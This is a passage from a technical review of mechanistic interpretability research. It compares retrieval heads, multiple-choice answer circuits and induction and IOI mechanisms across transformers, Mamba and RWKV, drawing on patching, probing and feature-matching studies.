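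The small number of retrieval heads and the effect of removing them are more informative, and both recur in other models. In Bayram's tests, retrieval heads made up 4.1% of heads in Llama-2-7B, 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, 7.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% in OLMo-2-7B. Masking 87 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect, and the same contrast appeared in a second model family.

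The set of heads identified as belonging to the type is much less stable. Bayram scored heads by their attention at the position where the answer began, and again by their attention as the model wrote out the answer. Of the heads selected by either method, only 22% were selected by both in Qwen2.5, and 47% in OLMo-2. The two methods may be finding heads for different steps, with some locating the needle and others continuing the copy.

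*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) reports that heads chosen by literal copying generalise poorly from one kind of text to another. *DySCO* (2026) describes the original retrieval heads as a universal set but uses heads chosen by their attention from the question to the context. Because the two sets are chosen differently, a claim about one doesn't necessarily hold for the other.

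Even with a single test, the active heads change from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an average of 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B met the copying criterion at each step, and 238 of its 1,024 heads met it at least once. By the same measure, the active heads had an overlap of 0.35 with the 20 highest-scoring heads. The overlap fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to the top 100, and they conclude that the active heads don't simply come from a somewhat larger fixed set.

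Their figures instead suggest that the set of active heads changes at each step, but mostly within the same tenth of the model's heads. If 13 heads are active and the list has 100, the overlap can't exceed 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all the active heads were on the list.

Some evidence suggests that retrieval heads in different families also work similarly. Rotary embeddings rotate some dimensions of queries and keys quickly and others slowly, and the slow ones change little even over long distances. When Bayram zeroed the slowest 32 of the 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads, recall fell from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. The effect had the same direction in all five models tested, from the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, although some results come from a single run.

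This shows which part of the query and key the heads use to match distant text, but not where the information in the query comes from. None of these studies used path patching to trace which earlier heads supply that information. The evidence therefore shows that retrieval heads, at least as a group, play the same causal role in different model families, but not yet that they use the same algorithm.

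## Multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla 70B

Before 2023, researchers had traced circuits by hand only in small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, a skill that smaller Chinchilla models don't have.

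### From the answer to its letter

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt contained a question and four options on separate lines, labelled (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer: (". The model had to continue with a letter.

Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and option B is Paris. The model has to work out that Paris is right, and then get from "Paris" to "B". Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step, which is a separate skill. They compared how often three sizes of Chinchilla chose the right letter with how often they scored the right option's text highest. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

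| Chinchilla size | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model has some of the knowledge but can't express it as an answer letter. It also failed on artificial questions that only required matching an option to a given word fragment, while the 70B model did well. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the skill isn't inherently hard and that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data.

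### The components that write the letter

The researchers began with direct logit attribution, as Wang and colleagues had for the IOI task. Because there are four possible answers instead of two, they measured how much each component raised the right letter compared with the average of all four. If a component adds $\Delta_c$ to the logit of letter $c$, its net effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\Delta_A + \Delta_B + \Delta_C + \Delta_D\right).$$

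A head that adds 3 to the correct letter and 1 to each of the other three scores 1.5, while a head that adds 3 to all four scores zero. The measure therefore excludes components that only make it more likely that some letter comes next.

They averaged each component's direct effect over 128 questions from six topics on which Chinchilla does well. 32 heads and 13 MLPs, less than 1% of the model's heads and MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The 80% is a share of direct effects, not a faithfulness score, and it leaves out components that lower the right letter's logit.

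Lieberum and colleagues tested the 45 components together by running the model on one question and replacing these components' outputs with the ones they had produced on another. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question. The 45 components are therefore enough to carry the answer to the output, but they didn't necessarily work it out, because earlier layers had already processed the second question when the researchers recorded the outputs. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of patching finds only a cross-section of the circuit.

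The evidence for any single component is weaker than the evidence for the group. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them individually, perhaps because later components weaken a letter that is already too strong. On questions where B was the right answer, almost all of the 45 components had a negative effect when patched, and the paper has no explanation for this.

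### Correct-letter heads and content gatherers

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads by where they attend from the final token, giving more weight to positions with large value vectors. They found four main types, without sharp boundaries between them:

- Correct-letter heads attend to the label of the right option and raise that letter's score.
- Single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever option is right.
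- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

Most of the 13 MLPs are also specialised. They contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are correct, and otherwise have little effect or do some harm. The correct-letter heads are the components most likely to be part of a general method, and one of them, 40.62, has a larger direct effect than any other.

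The output heads attend to the labels themselves. The model could instead have used a method closer to induction, copying each label onto the text of its option, then attending to the right text and reading off the letter. Because a label comes before its option, the token "B" can't contain any information about the text that follows it, so something else has to direct the heads to the right label.

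Path patching to the correct-letter heads' queries traced this information to heads 19.51, 24.18 and 26.20, which attend from the final token to the last words of the correct option and bring information about it to the final position. Lieberum and colleagues called these heads content gatherers, a name Merullo and colleagues later used for similar heads in GPT-2 medium. Head 24.18 matters most. It adds little to the correct letter's logit directly but has a very large effect through the correct-letter heads.

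MLPs, mostly those after layer 15, add the letter's identity to the residual stream at the label position. Different correct-letter heads rely on somewhat different MLPs.

The study doesn't explain how the content gatherers find the right option. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the query is a compressed version of the question and matches the option that best answers it.

### The letter B or the second option

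When B is right, a correct-letter head's query might match "the letter B" or "the second item in the list". To find out which, the researchers looked for the part of the queries and keys that distinguishes one label from another. They split each query and key into its average over many questions and a remainder, which turns the attention score into four terms:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta_q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta_k + \delta_q \cdot \delta_k.$$

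Only the last term indicated the right label. The researchers then found the three directions along which the remainders varied most, which captured about 65% to 80% of the variation, depending on the head. On ordinary questions, the heads worked just as well when their attention to the labels used only these three directions.

In this three-dimensional space, the keys for the four labels sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points roughly towards the correct label's corner. Part of this result is guaranteed, because any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The more informative findings are that the same three directions work for both queries and keys, and that the heads work just as well without the other directions.

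With the labels A to D, the second item is always labelled B. The researchers therefore altered the prompts and tested whether the directions they had found on A to D still worked.

| Change to the prompt | Result with the same three directions |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
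| Numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing |

With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but their components in this space were shorter. Length matters because it scales the attention scores. In an invented example, the right label's score is 4 points above each of the others, which gives it about 95% of the attention among the four labels. If the query and key both shrink by 30%, the gap falls to about 2 points and the share to about 70%.

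The three directions therefore seem to represent both the item's place in the list and its letter. They probably don't represent the item's position in the whole text, because the compressed attention worked even when the two questions had different lengths.

The results for numbers are harder to interpret because Lieberum and colleagues changed the layout of the prompt as well as the labels. They had to do this because of how the tokenizer splits numbers in brackets. As with the wording of IOI sentences, an explanation that works for one format may be incomplete for another.

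### Methods that carried over, and a circuit with nothing to compare

The study gives good evidence that the methods work on a model of this size. Lieberum and colleagues used logit attribution, attention plots and patching to narrow more than 5,000 components down to 45, then used path patching to find the heads that direct some of them. But they describe their results as noisy and at times contradictory, and the work as very labour-intensive.

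The study wasn't designed to test whether a known circuit from a smaller model reappears in Chinchilla 70B. The smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task, so they had no working circuit to compare with the one in the 70B model. The researchers also didn't look for the IOI or greater-than circuits in Chinchilla, and they leave open whether other models answer multiple-choice questions the same way.

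The multiple-choice circuit resembles the IOI circuit. Correct-letter heads copy a token from the prompt, as name movers do, and other heads influence where they attend by changing their queries, as S-inhibition heads do. But nobody has shown that Chinchilla uses the same heads for both tasks, and the researchers didn't study what the correct-letter heads do on ordinary text.

### Choosing an option in open models

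*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied three models much smaller than Chinchilla 70B that can answer with a letter: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also used questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", to test OLMo at different points in training. OLMo's accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. This fits the suspicion that the skill depends on training more than on size.

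To find where the models' answer is determined, the researchers moved the correct option to a different place in the list and copied the final token's activations from one version of the prompt to the other, one layer at a time. In OLMo, the answer switched at layer 24 because of a single head. A few heads in later layers then raised the score of the answer's letter, and some of them did so only for particular letters, as in Chinchilla. Unlike Chinchilla's MLPs, OLMo's raised the scores of all four letters about equally on average.

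When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, OLMo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. OLMo switched to the prompt's labels only at layer 29, and Qwen at layer 23. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 in OLMo may represent the position of the correct answer, and layer 29 the label at that position.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found clearer evidence of two stages in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the answer from the models' activations. Just after the last option, a probe could identify the *position* of the right option, even with shuffled labels, but not its letter. The letter became readable only in later layers, at the tokens of "Answer: (". Probes can't show whether the model uses the information they detect, but the researchers report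 that patching also supported the two stages.

In Llama, the activations at the labels depended mainly on their position in the list, whereas in Qwen they changed substantially when the letters were shuffled. Position and letter were therefore more entangled in Qwen, as they were in Chinchilla's correct-letter heads.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, identified heads that select an option in four model families. They added a persuasive passage that made the model switch to a wrong answer, then reset one head at a time to the output it had without the passage. One or two heads in each model, which they call decision heads, had by far the largest effects. The table shows how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they reset each head, using a passage that argued for a wrong answer without naming it. For the last column, they restored only how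 the head divided its attention among the options.

| Model | Head | Whole output restored | Only attention among options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 17.24 | 67% | 62% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 29.11 | 73% | 66% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 18.19 | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.29 | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.31 | 35% | 29% |

Most of each head's effect therefore comes from where it attends. The same heads also ranked among the top three in their models when new evidence justified changing the answer, so their role isn't limited to persuasion.

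Decision heads attend mainly to the line break at the end of an option and copy a signal that identifies the option. Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads are closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads. This seems right for their attention and their effect on the choice. But Chinchilla's content gatherers work by changing the queries of correct-letter heads, and the pathway Sun and colleagues describe has no such step. Patching the path from head 17.24 in Llama to the queries of later heads would show whether the next part of the circuit matches too.

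Heads that read the end of an option seem to be common. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, looked for them in 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each head, they compared the query at the last token with the key at the line break after each option. The option that the best head matched was often right when the model's answer was wrong, and using that option as the answer raised accuracy by up to 27 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Ablating such heads reduced accuracy to near chance.

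These scores leave out the rotary position step, so they aren't the attention weights the model uses. Tulchinskii and colleagues also report that the choice of label symbols doesn't affect the heads, which we'd expect of heads that read the options' text.

### Do correct-letter heads recur?

There is much less evidence for correct-letter heads in open models. Wiegreffe and colleagues found heads that promote the right letter but didn't measure where they attend, so these may not be correct-letter heads. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that their method could use the label token instead of the line break in some models, but not consistently.

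The heads with the most similar attention pattern are in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four "copy" heads in it that concentrate their attention on one option label. But the selection rule compares the most-attended label with the others and doesn't require it to be the correct one. A head that always attended to "A" could meet this rule, whereas in Chinchilla it would be a single-letter head. The strength of this attention also varied with the set of labels, so these heads depend on the format, as the ones in Chinchilla do.

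Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues with evidence that models first compute the position of the right option and then use it to look up the letter. A correct-letter head could do that lookup. The open models seem to follow the same order of steps as Chinchilla, but none of these studies establishes that the same type of head does the lookup.

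## Transformer circuits in Mamba and RWKV

GPT-2, Llama and Chinchilla differ in size and training, but all of them use attention heads to move information between tokens. Mamba and RWKV have no such heads, so researchers can't look for a name mover or an induction head in them directly. They must instead compare causal roles, by checking whether some part of Mamba does the job that a head does in GPT-2, or algorithms, by checking whether the whole computation follows the same steps.

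### A running memory in place of attention

A transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. A recurrent model keeps only a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every token. Each Mamba layer divides its input into channels (2,048 of them in the model with 370 million parameters), and each channel has its own small state vector $h$. If $x_t$ is the channel's input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is what it reads out, then, leaving out a term that passes $x_t$ straight through,

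$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + b_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t \cdot h_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of $a_t$ are between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the old state survives. If an entry stays at 0.9, only 12% of what a token wrote there is left after 20 more tokens. At 0.99, 82% is left.

Mamba computes $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ from the current input, so it can store a name and ignore filler words. A single number, the step size $\Delta_t$, controls both forgetting and writing. A large step overwrites the state, and a small one leaves it almost unchanged.

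Writing the recurrence out in full shows how close this is to attention:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \big[\,c_t \cdot (a_t \odot \cdots \odot a_{j+1} \odot b_j)\,\big]\; x_j.$$

The bracket acts as an attention weight, with $c_t$ as the query and $b_j$ as the key, so researchers can plot something like an attention pattern for Mamba. But these weights don't have to add up to one, and the model can't recover a token that has faded from the state.

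Mamba also has a short convolution in each layer. Before a channel updates its state, the convolution mixes the channel's current input with its inputs at up to three preceding tokens, using fixed weights. In "John and", for example, the update at "and" can include information about "John". RWKV instead blends each token's input with the previous token's before updating its state.

### Layer 39 and the shifted names

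Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied Mamba-370M, the smallest Mamba model that did the task well (about 96% accuracy). Their prompts have three names because they found that prompts with two were too simple and gave misleading results. In one prompt, which begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren", the three go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, so the answer is "Lucas". Mamba therefore had to rule out two names, while GPT-2 small had to rule out one.

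One experiment replaced the input of a single layer at a single token with its value from a prompt where a name had changed. The answer changed most for layers 0 and 39, out of 48. Deleting either layer's output was also very damaging, although the model could lose about half of its layers with little effect.

Another experiment tested which layers need to move information between tokens. The researchers gave every layer's convolution its inputs from the altered prompt, so that no layer could carry the relevant information from one token to another. They then restored layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 always came first. Layer 15 was also in every final set, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them, so layer 0 probably acts mostly on each token separately. The researchers left layer 15 for later study.

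Layer 39 adds each name to its state one token late, after its convolution copies the name forward, for example from "Isaac" to the comma after it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso checked this by patching the parts of the convolution separately. At the position just after a name, the part that mattered was the one that reads the previous token. They don't know why the model delays names this way.

They then used the shift to edit the model's answer. They averaged the input to layer 39's state over 50 to 100 prompts for each name in each of the five places where a name can occur. To change one name into another, they subtracted the old name's average and added the new one's. The model's output switched to the intended name more than 95% of the time.

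The averages for the first three places were interchangeable, but those for the fourth and fifth were much less compatible with them. An earlier layer may have marked the names in the last two places as repeats, which they always are, or only as belonging to the second sentence. Layer 39's own convolution can't explain the difference, because in practice it reaches back just two tokens, and those look alike for the third and fifth names.

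| Step in GPT-2 small | Evidence in Mamba-370M |
|---|---|
| Detect that a name has occurred before | Indirect: first and second mentions reach layer 39 in different forms |
| Steer the final position away from the repeated name | Not tested |
| Bring the remaining name to the final position | Good: layer 39 does this |
| Turn that name into a prediction | Later layers not analysed |
| Lower the answer's score, or compensate for lost heads | Not tested |

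There is also good evidence that layer 39 writes its answer only to the final position. In an automatically found circuit with 85.2% accuracy, cutting all of the layer's connections from other positions lowered accuracy only slightly, to 83.8%.

Layer 39 therefore has roughly the causal role of the name movers. But the 95% result doesn't show how the model rules out "Lauren" and "Isaac", since editing the stored answer would change the output of any model that copies a name from the prompt. At the second mention of a name, the model may write the opposite of what it wrote at the first, so that repeated names cancel in the state, though Ensign and Garriga-Alonso didn't test this. That would resemble Adhikari's toy transformer more than GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers.

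Their result is also much coarser than the GPT-2 circuit. A name mover is one of 144 heads, whereas layer 39 is a whole layer with 2,048 channels and could contain several steps.

### Induction in a single layer

Induction is easier to compare because the transformer mechanism has only two steps. In "red fish moon cup red", a previous-token head marks "fish" as following "red", and a later induction head uses that mark to find "fish" and copy it.

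*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traced the same behaviour in Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. The study used path patching on random sequences in which the repeated token was 8 to 128 positions after its first occurrence. The table restates the tests using the colour example. Each row gives the change in the logit of "fish" when one quantity in layer 17 is replaced by its value from a sequence with a different token. The range covers the five distances tested.

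| Replaced quantity in layer 17 | Token that differs | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| State just before the second "red" | "fish" | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Input to the state at "moon" | "fish" | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to the convolution at "fish" | "fish" | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to the convolution at the first "red" | "red" | −8.3 to −11.4 |

Replacing the state in layer 20 lowered the logit by at most 2, and replacing it in most other layers had little effect. In layer 17, replacing the input to the state at "red", "fish" or the tokens after "moon" changed almost nothing.

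The convolution at "moon" combines the two preceding words, "red" and "fish", and writes the pair into the state. At the second "red", the model reads "fish" back out. The pair enters the state one token later than necessary, since the convolution at "fish" already covers both words. Wang, Ge and colleagues call this the off-by-one pattern. They also saw it in the same model on IOI sentences, where information about each name entered the state at the following token. The pattern therefore isn't just a peculiarity of layer 39 in Mamba-370M, though they can't explain it either.

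They conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. The two main steps are the same, since both models store a token together with its predecessor and then look it up by that predecessor. But a standard transformer needs heads in two layers, while Mamba does both steps in layer 17, first in the convolution and then in the state. Mamba's convolution seems to help in the same way as the modified keys that let Olsson and colleagues' one-layer transformers learn induction.

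### Recall in models trained for the purpose

Pretrained models differ in many ways besides architecture. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) reduced these differences by training small models of seven architectures on the same synthetic task. Each example lists pairs of keys and values and then repeats one key. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3.

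To find out where a model links C to 3, they changed the first C to another key, which removed the information needed to answer. They then restored the original activation at one token, at the input to the second layer. If restoring it at the value (the 3) recovers the answer, the first layer has stored the key there, as in transformer induction. If restoring it at the final C recovers the answer instead, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table shows the probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest models of five designs.

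| Design | Unchanged | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 4 |
| Based | 99 | 7 | 8 | 99 | 7 |
| Mamba | 90 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| DeltaNet | 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 |
| Hyena | 30 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 30 |

Based and DeltaNet both use linear attention, which drops the softmax so that a fixed-size state can summarise the earlier keys and values. Based, which also has separate layers of short convolutions, gives a result that resembles a transformer's, while DeltaNet's result resembles Mamba's. Linear attention therefore doesn't by itself determine which mechanism a model learns.

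The test found no sign of induction in Mamba on this task, but it covers only what passes between layers, so Arora and colleagues repeated it inside the layers. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution had moved the earlier key to the *next key* in the list. For the pair "C 3", that is the F after it, one token past the value. The off-by-one pattern therefore also appears in models trained from scratch on a different task. Arora and colleagues count Mamba's method as induction in a broader sense, with association and retrieval as separate stages.

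The convolution was essential on this task. Mamba failed when the convolution covered only the current token and succeeded once it covered two.

The researchers also designed a harder task, in which a tree structure links keys and values that need not be adjacent. The distance between related words also varies in natural language, as it does between "John" and "chicken" in "John had chicken" and "John decided to have chicken". Mamba again retrieved the answer in one layer when it had its convolution. It still learned the task without the convolution, but it stored the key at the value in one layer and looked it up in the next, as a transformer does. The largest Mamba model gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly above Based's 92.2%.

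A recurrent model can therefore learn either arrangement, depending on the task and on small details of the design. Mamba matches a transformer on one task but may work differently on another. These models are also tiny and were trained only on the synthetic task, so models trained on ordinary text may learn different mechanisms.

### Choosing an answer letter at seven billion parameters

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied large pretrained models and found a mechanism that spans two layers. Recurrent models often do worse than transformers on MMLU, the exam benchmark that Lieberum and colleagues used with Chinchilla, even when they store about as much knowledge. Bick and colleagues traced this gap to how the models select an answer letter.

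They describe two kinds of component. A gather head collects the tokens of one answer option, such as "B. Access Point", at the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads these line breaks and gives the most weight to the one that ends the correct option. For Mamba, a "head" means a channel or group of channels, and the bracketed term in the unrolled equation serves as its attention weights.

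In Llama-3.1-8B, the main pair of heads is 16.22 (gather) and 17.24 (aggregate). The researchers removed the layers after 17 and all the other heads in layers 16 and 17. The remaining model scored 66.3% on MMLU, but removing either head lowered this to about 25%, which is chance level. Its score on knowledge tests stayed at 39% throughout.

Bick and colleagues equate these heads with Chinchilla's content gatherers and correct-letter heads, but the match is loose. Chinchilla's content gatherers read the right option from the end of the prompt, which is closer to what the aggregate head does, and its correct-letter heads attend to the labels instead of the line breaks. Head 17.24 is more like the decision head that Sun and colleagues found in Llama-3 8B, which is also numbered 17.24 and also reads the ends of the options.

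The same two steps appeared in two recurrent models, though less cleanly:

| Model | Design | Aggregate heads kept | Share of original MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 1 | 98% |
| Llamba-8B | Mamba-2 | 2 | 95% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba | 4 | 86% |

The researchers also restricted what the heads in these reduced models could read. Gather heads could read only within an option, and aggregate heads could read only the ends of the options. They report that this didn't lower accuracy. Without these restrictions, the heads in the recurrent models also read neighbouring tokens, perhaps because a gradually changing state makes it hard to pick out a single position.

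The agreement between Llama and Llamba is weak evidence that different architectures develop the same circuit, because Llamba was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer. Its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's, 16 and 17. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence because it was not trained to imitate Llama, and its heads are also near the middle, in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

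Arora and colleagues had reported that a single layer performs retrieval in Mamba. Bick and colleagues see a conflict with that account and attribute it to the difference between toy tasks and real text. The length of the answers may also matter. A convolution that covers four tokens can join a key to a neighbouring value, but it can't summarise a long answer option. Mamba used two layers when its convolution was removed, which fits this explanation, although with the convolution it used only one layer on the tree task.

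### Attention layers inside recurrent models

Hybrid models combine many recurrent layers with a few attention layers, and either kind can learn a given step of a computation. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues disabled nine of its attention heads at the final position only, so the heads could still gather information at earlier positions but couldn't aggregate it at the last one. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the score on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. The recurrent layers, which were left intact, evidently couldn't do the aggregation alone.

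The researchers also replaced the layers of a recurrent model with Llama's original transformer layers, one at a time. The recurrent model was a version of Llamba in which each layer had been trained to imitate one Llama layer, but the whole model had not been trained together. It scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for Llama. Most swaps left the score unchanged or lowered it, but swapping in layer 17 raised it to 50%. Head 17.24 alone raised it to 44%, and adding head 17.27 produced the rest of the gain.

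This is unusually direct evidence about causal role, since a single transformer head supplied most of what the recurrent layer lacked. The method works only because Llamba's other layers had learned to produce the kind of inputs that Llama's layer 17 was trained on, so it could not be used to move a head from Llama into Falcon-Mamba.

### Two nearly separate sets of heads with the same effect

All these comparisons assume that the important components researchers find in a model are the only ones. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested this assumption in Mamba-2, where the channels of a head share one step size. They studied what they call the state sink, in which some heads take unusually large steps at the start of a text and at line breaks, and so write heavily into the state.

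In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the researchers selected 254 heads, about 5% of the total, that responded specifically to the start of the text. Silencing these heads raised the model's loss at line breaks by 6.8 nats more than silencing random sets of the same size. (Each additional nat of loss divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7.) Selecting the most active heads instead gave another set of 254, with an effect of 7.3 nats. The two sets shared only 13 heads.

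The shared heads might have caused all of these effects, so Jiang and Zhang also silenced the unshared heads in each set alone. The effects were 6.6 and 1.7 nats. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, silencing the unshared heads was harmful only for the second set. It was always harmful for at least one set, but which one depended on the model and the tokens measured.

The heads' importance didn't come from the step size used to identify them. Changing the step size moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The step-size change was fairly mild, though, because each head kept a learned default step size.

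Mamba-2 2.7B retrieved a hidden item in all 30 tests, but in none after these heads were removed. Removing equally active heads of other kinds left retrieval almost perfect.

Jiang and Zhang report that the original Mamba and Pythia don't have this problem and suggest that the shared step size causes it. Their retrieval test makes the contrast less clear, because removing equally active but unspecialised channels from Mamba 2.8B also reduced retrieval to zero. More than one set of channels therefore seems to be critical there too. The models also differ in training data and state size.

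If two selection rules can produce nearly separate sets of components in one model, then finding different sets in two models is poor evidence that their mechanisms differ. This affects any comparison that relies on lists of components, even though the state sink isn't the IOI or induction circuit and sets of 254 heads are much larger than most circuits found by hand. Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting components in two different ways and then ablating the parts that don't overlap.

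### Similar features, and what is known about RWKV

A comparison of features avoids the problem of matching heads with channels. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, with 24,576 features per layer. The two models learned from the same dataset and split text into the same tokens. The researchers ran a million tokens through both and, for each Pythia feature $i$, found the Mamba feature $j$ whose activations $v_j$ rose and fell most closely with its own:

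$$\rho_i = \max_j\, \mathrm{corr}(v_i,\, v_j).$$

Features in Pythia and Mamba had an average similarity score of 0.74. Two Pythia models trained from different seeds scored 0.76, and two sets of autoencoders trained on the *same* Pythia model scored 0.81. Much of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore comes from the autoencoders, and changing the architecture lowered the score only slightly more than changing the seed did. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths in Pythia and Mamba, but individual neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity.

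The true gap may be slightly larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but only about 295,000 in the other Pythia model. With more candidates, a high maximum is more likely to occur by chance.

The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Features for more complex patterns typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.8. Two models that read the same text both need to represent its words, so these correlations are weak evidence about how either model computes an answer. A feature for "Mary" could exist in both Mamba and Pythia even if they solved IOI in completely different ways.

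Wang, Ge and colleagues repeated the feature comparison with an RWKV-4 model of 169 million parameters. The results were nearly the same, though the correlations were slightly lower, which they think may be due to how the autoencoders were trained. They didn't repeat the induction experiment, so their evidence for RWKV covers features but not circuits.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, covered RWKV as well, but their subject was whether researchers' *methods* carry over. They tried three:

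- Steering adds a vector to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. It worked in Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-5 7B, often less strongly than in transformers of similar size. In Mamba it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a matched transformer.
- The tuned lens reads a provisional prediction from each layer. In Mamba and RWKV-4, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth.
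- Linear probes looked for the right answer in models that had learned to give wrong ones whenever the name "Bob" appeared. With one standard type of probe, a true answer outscored a false one 76% of the time in Mamba and 69% in the matched transformer. They didn't run this test on RWKV.

None of these methods depends on which components perform the computation. The tuned lens, for example, needs only a residual stream. Paulo and colleagues note that they didn't examine circuits. Patching also worked in the IOI and induction studies of Mamba, but a method that works in two models can find a different mechanism in each.

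The induction experiment would be a good next test for RWKV. Mamba needed only a two-token convolution to learn associative recall, and RWKV also blends neighbouring tokens in pairs. If blending two tokens is enough, RWKV should be able to store a token with its predecessor and retrieve it within a single layer. Patching the state one token at a time, as in Mamba's layer 17, would show whether RWKV does this and whether the pair also enters the state one token late.
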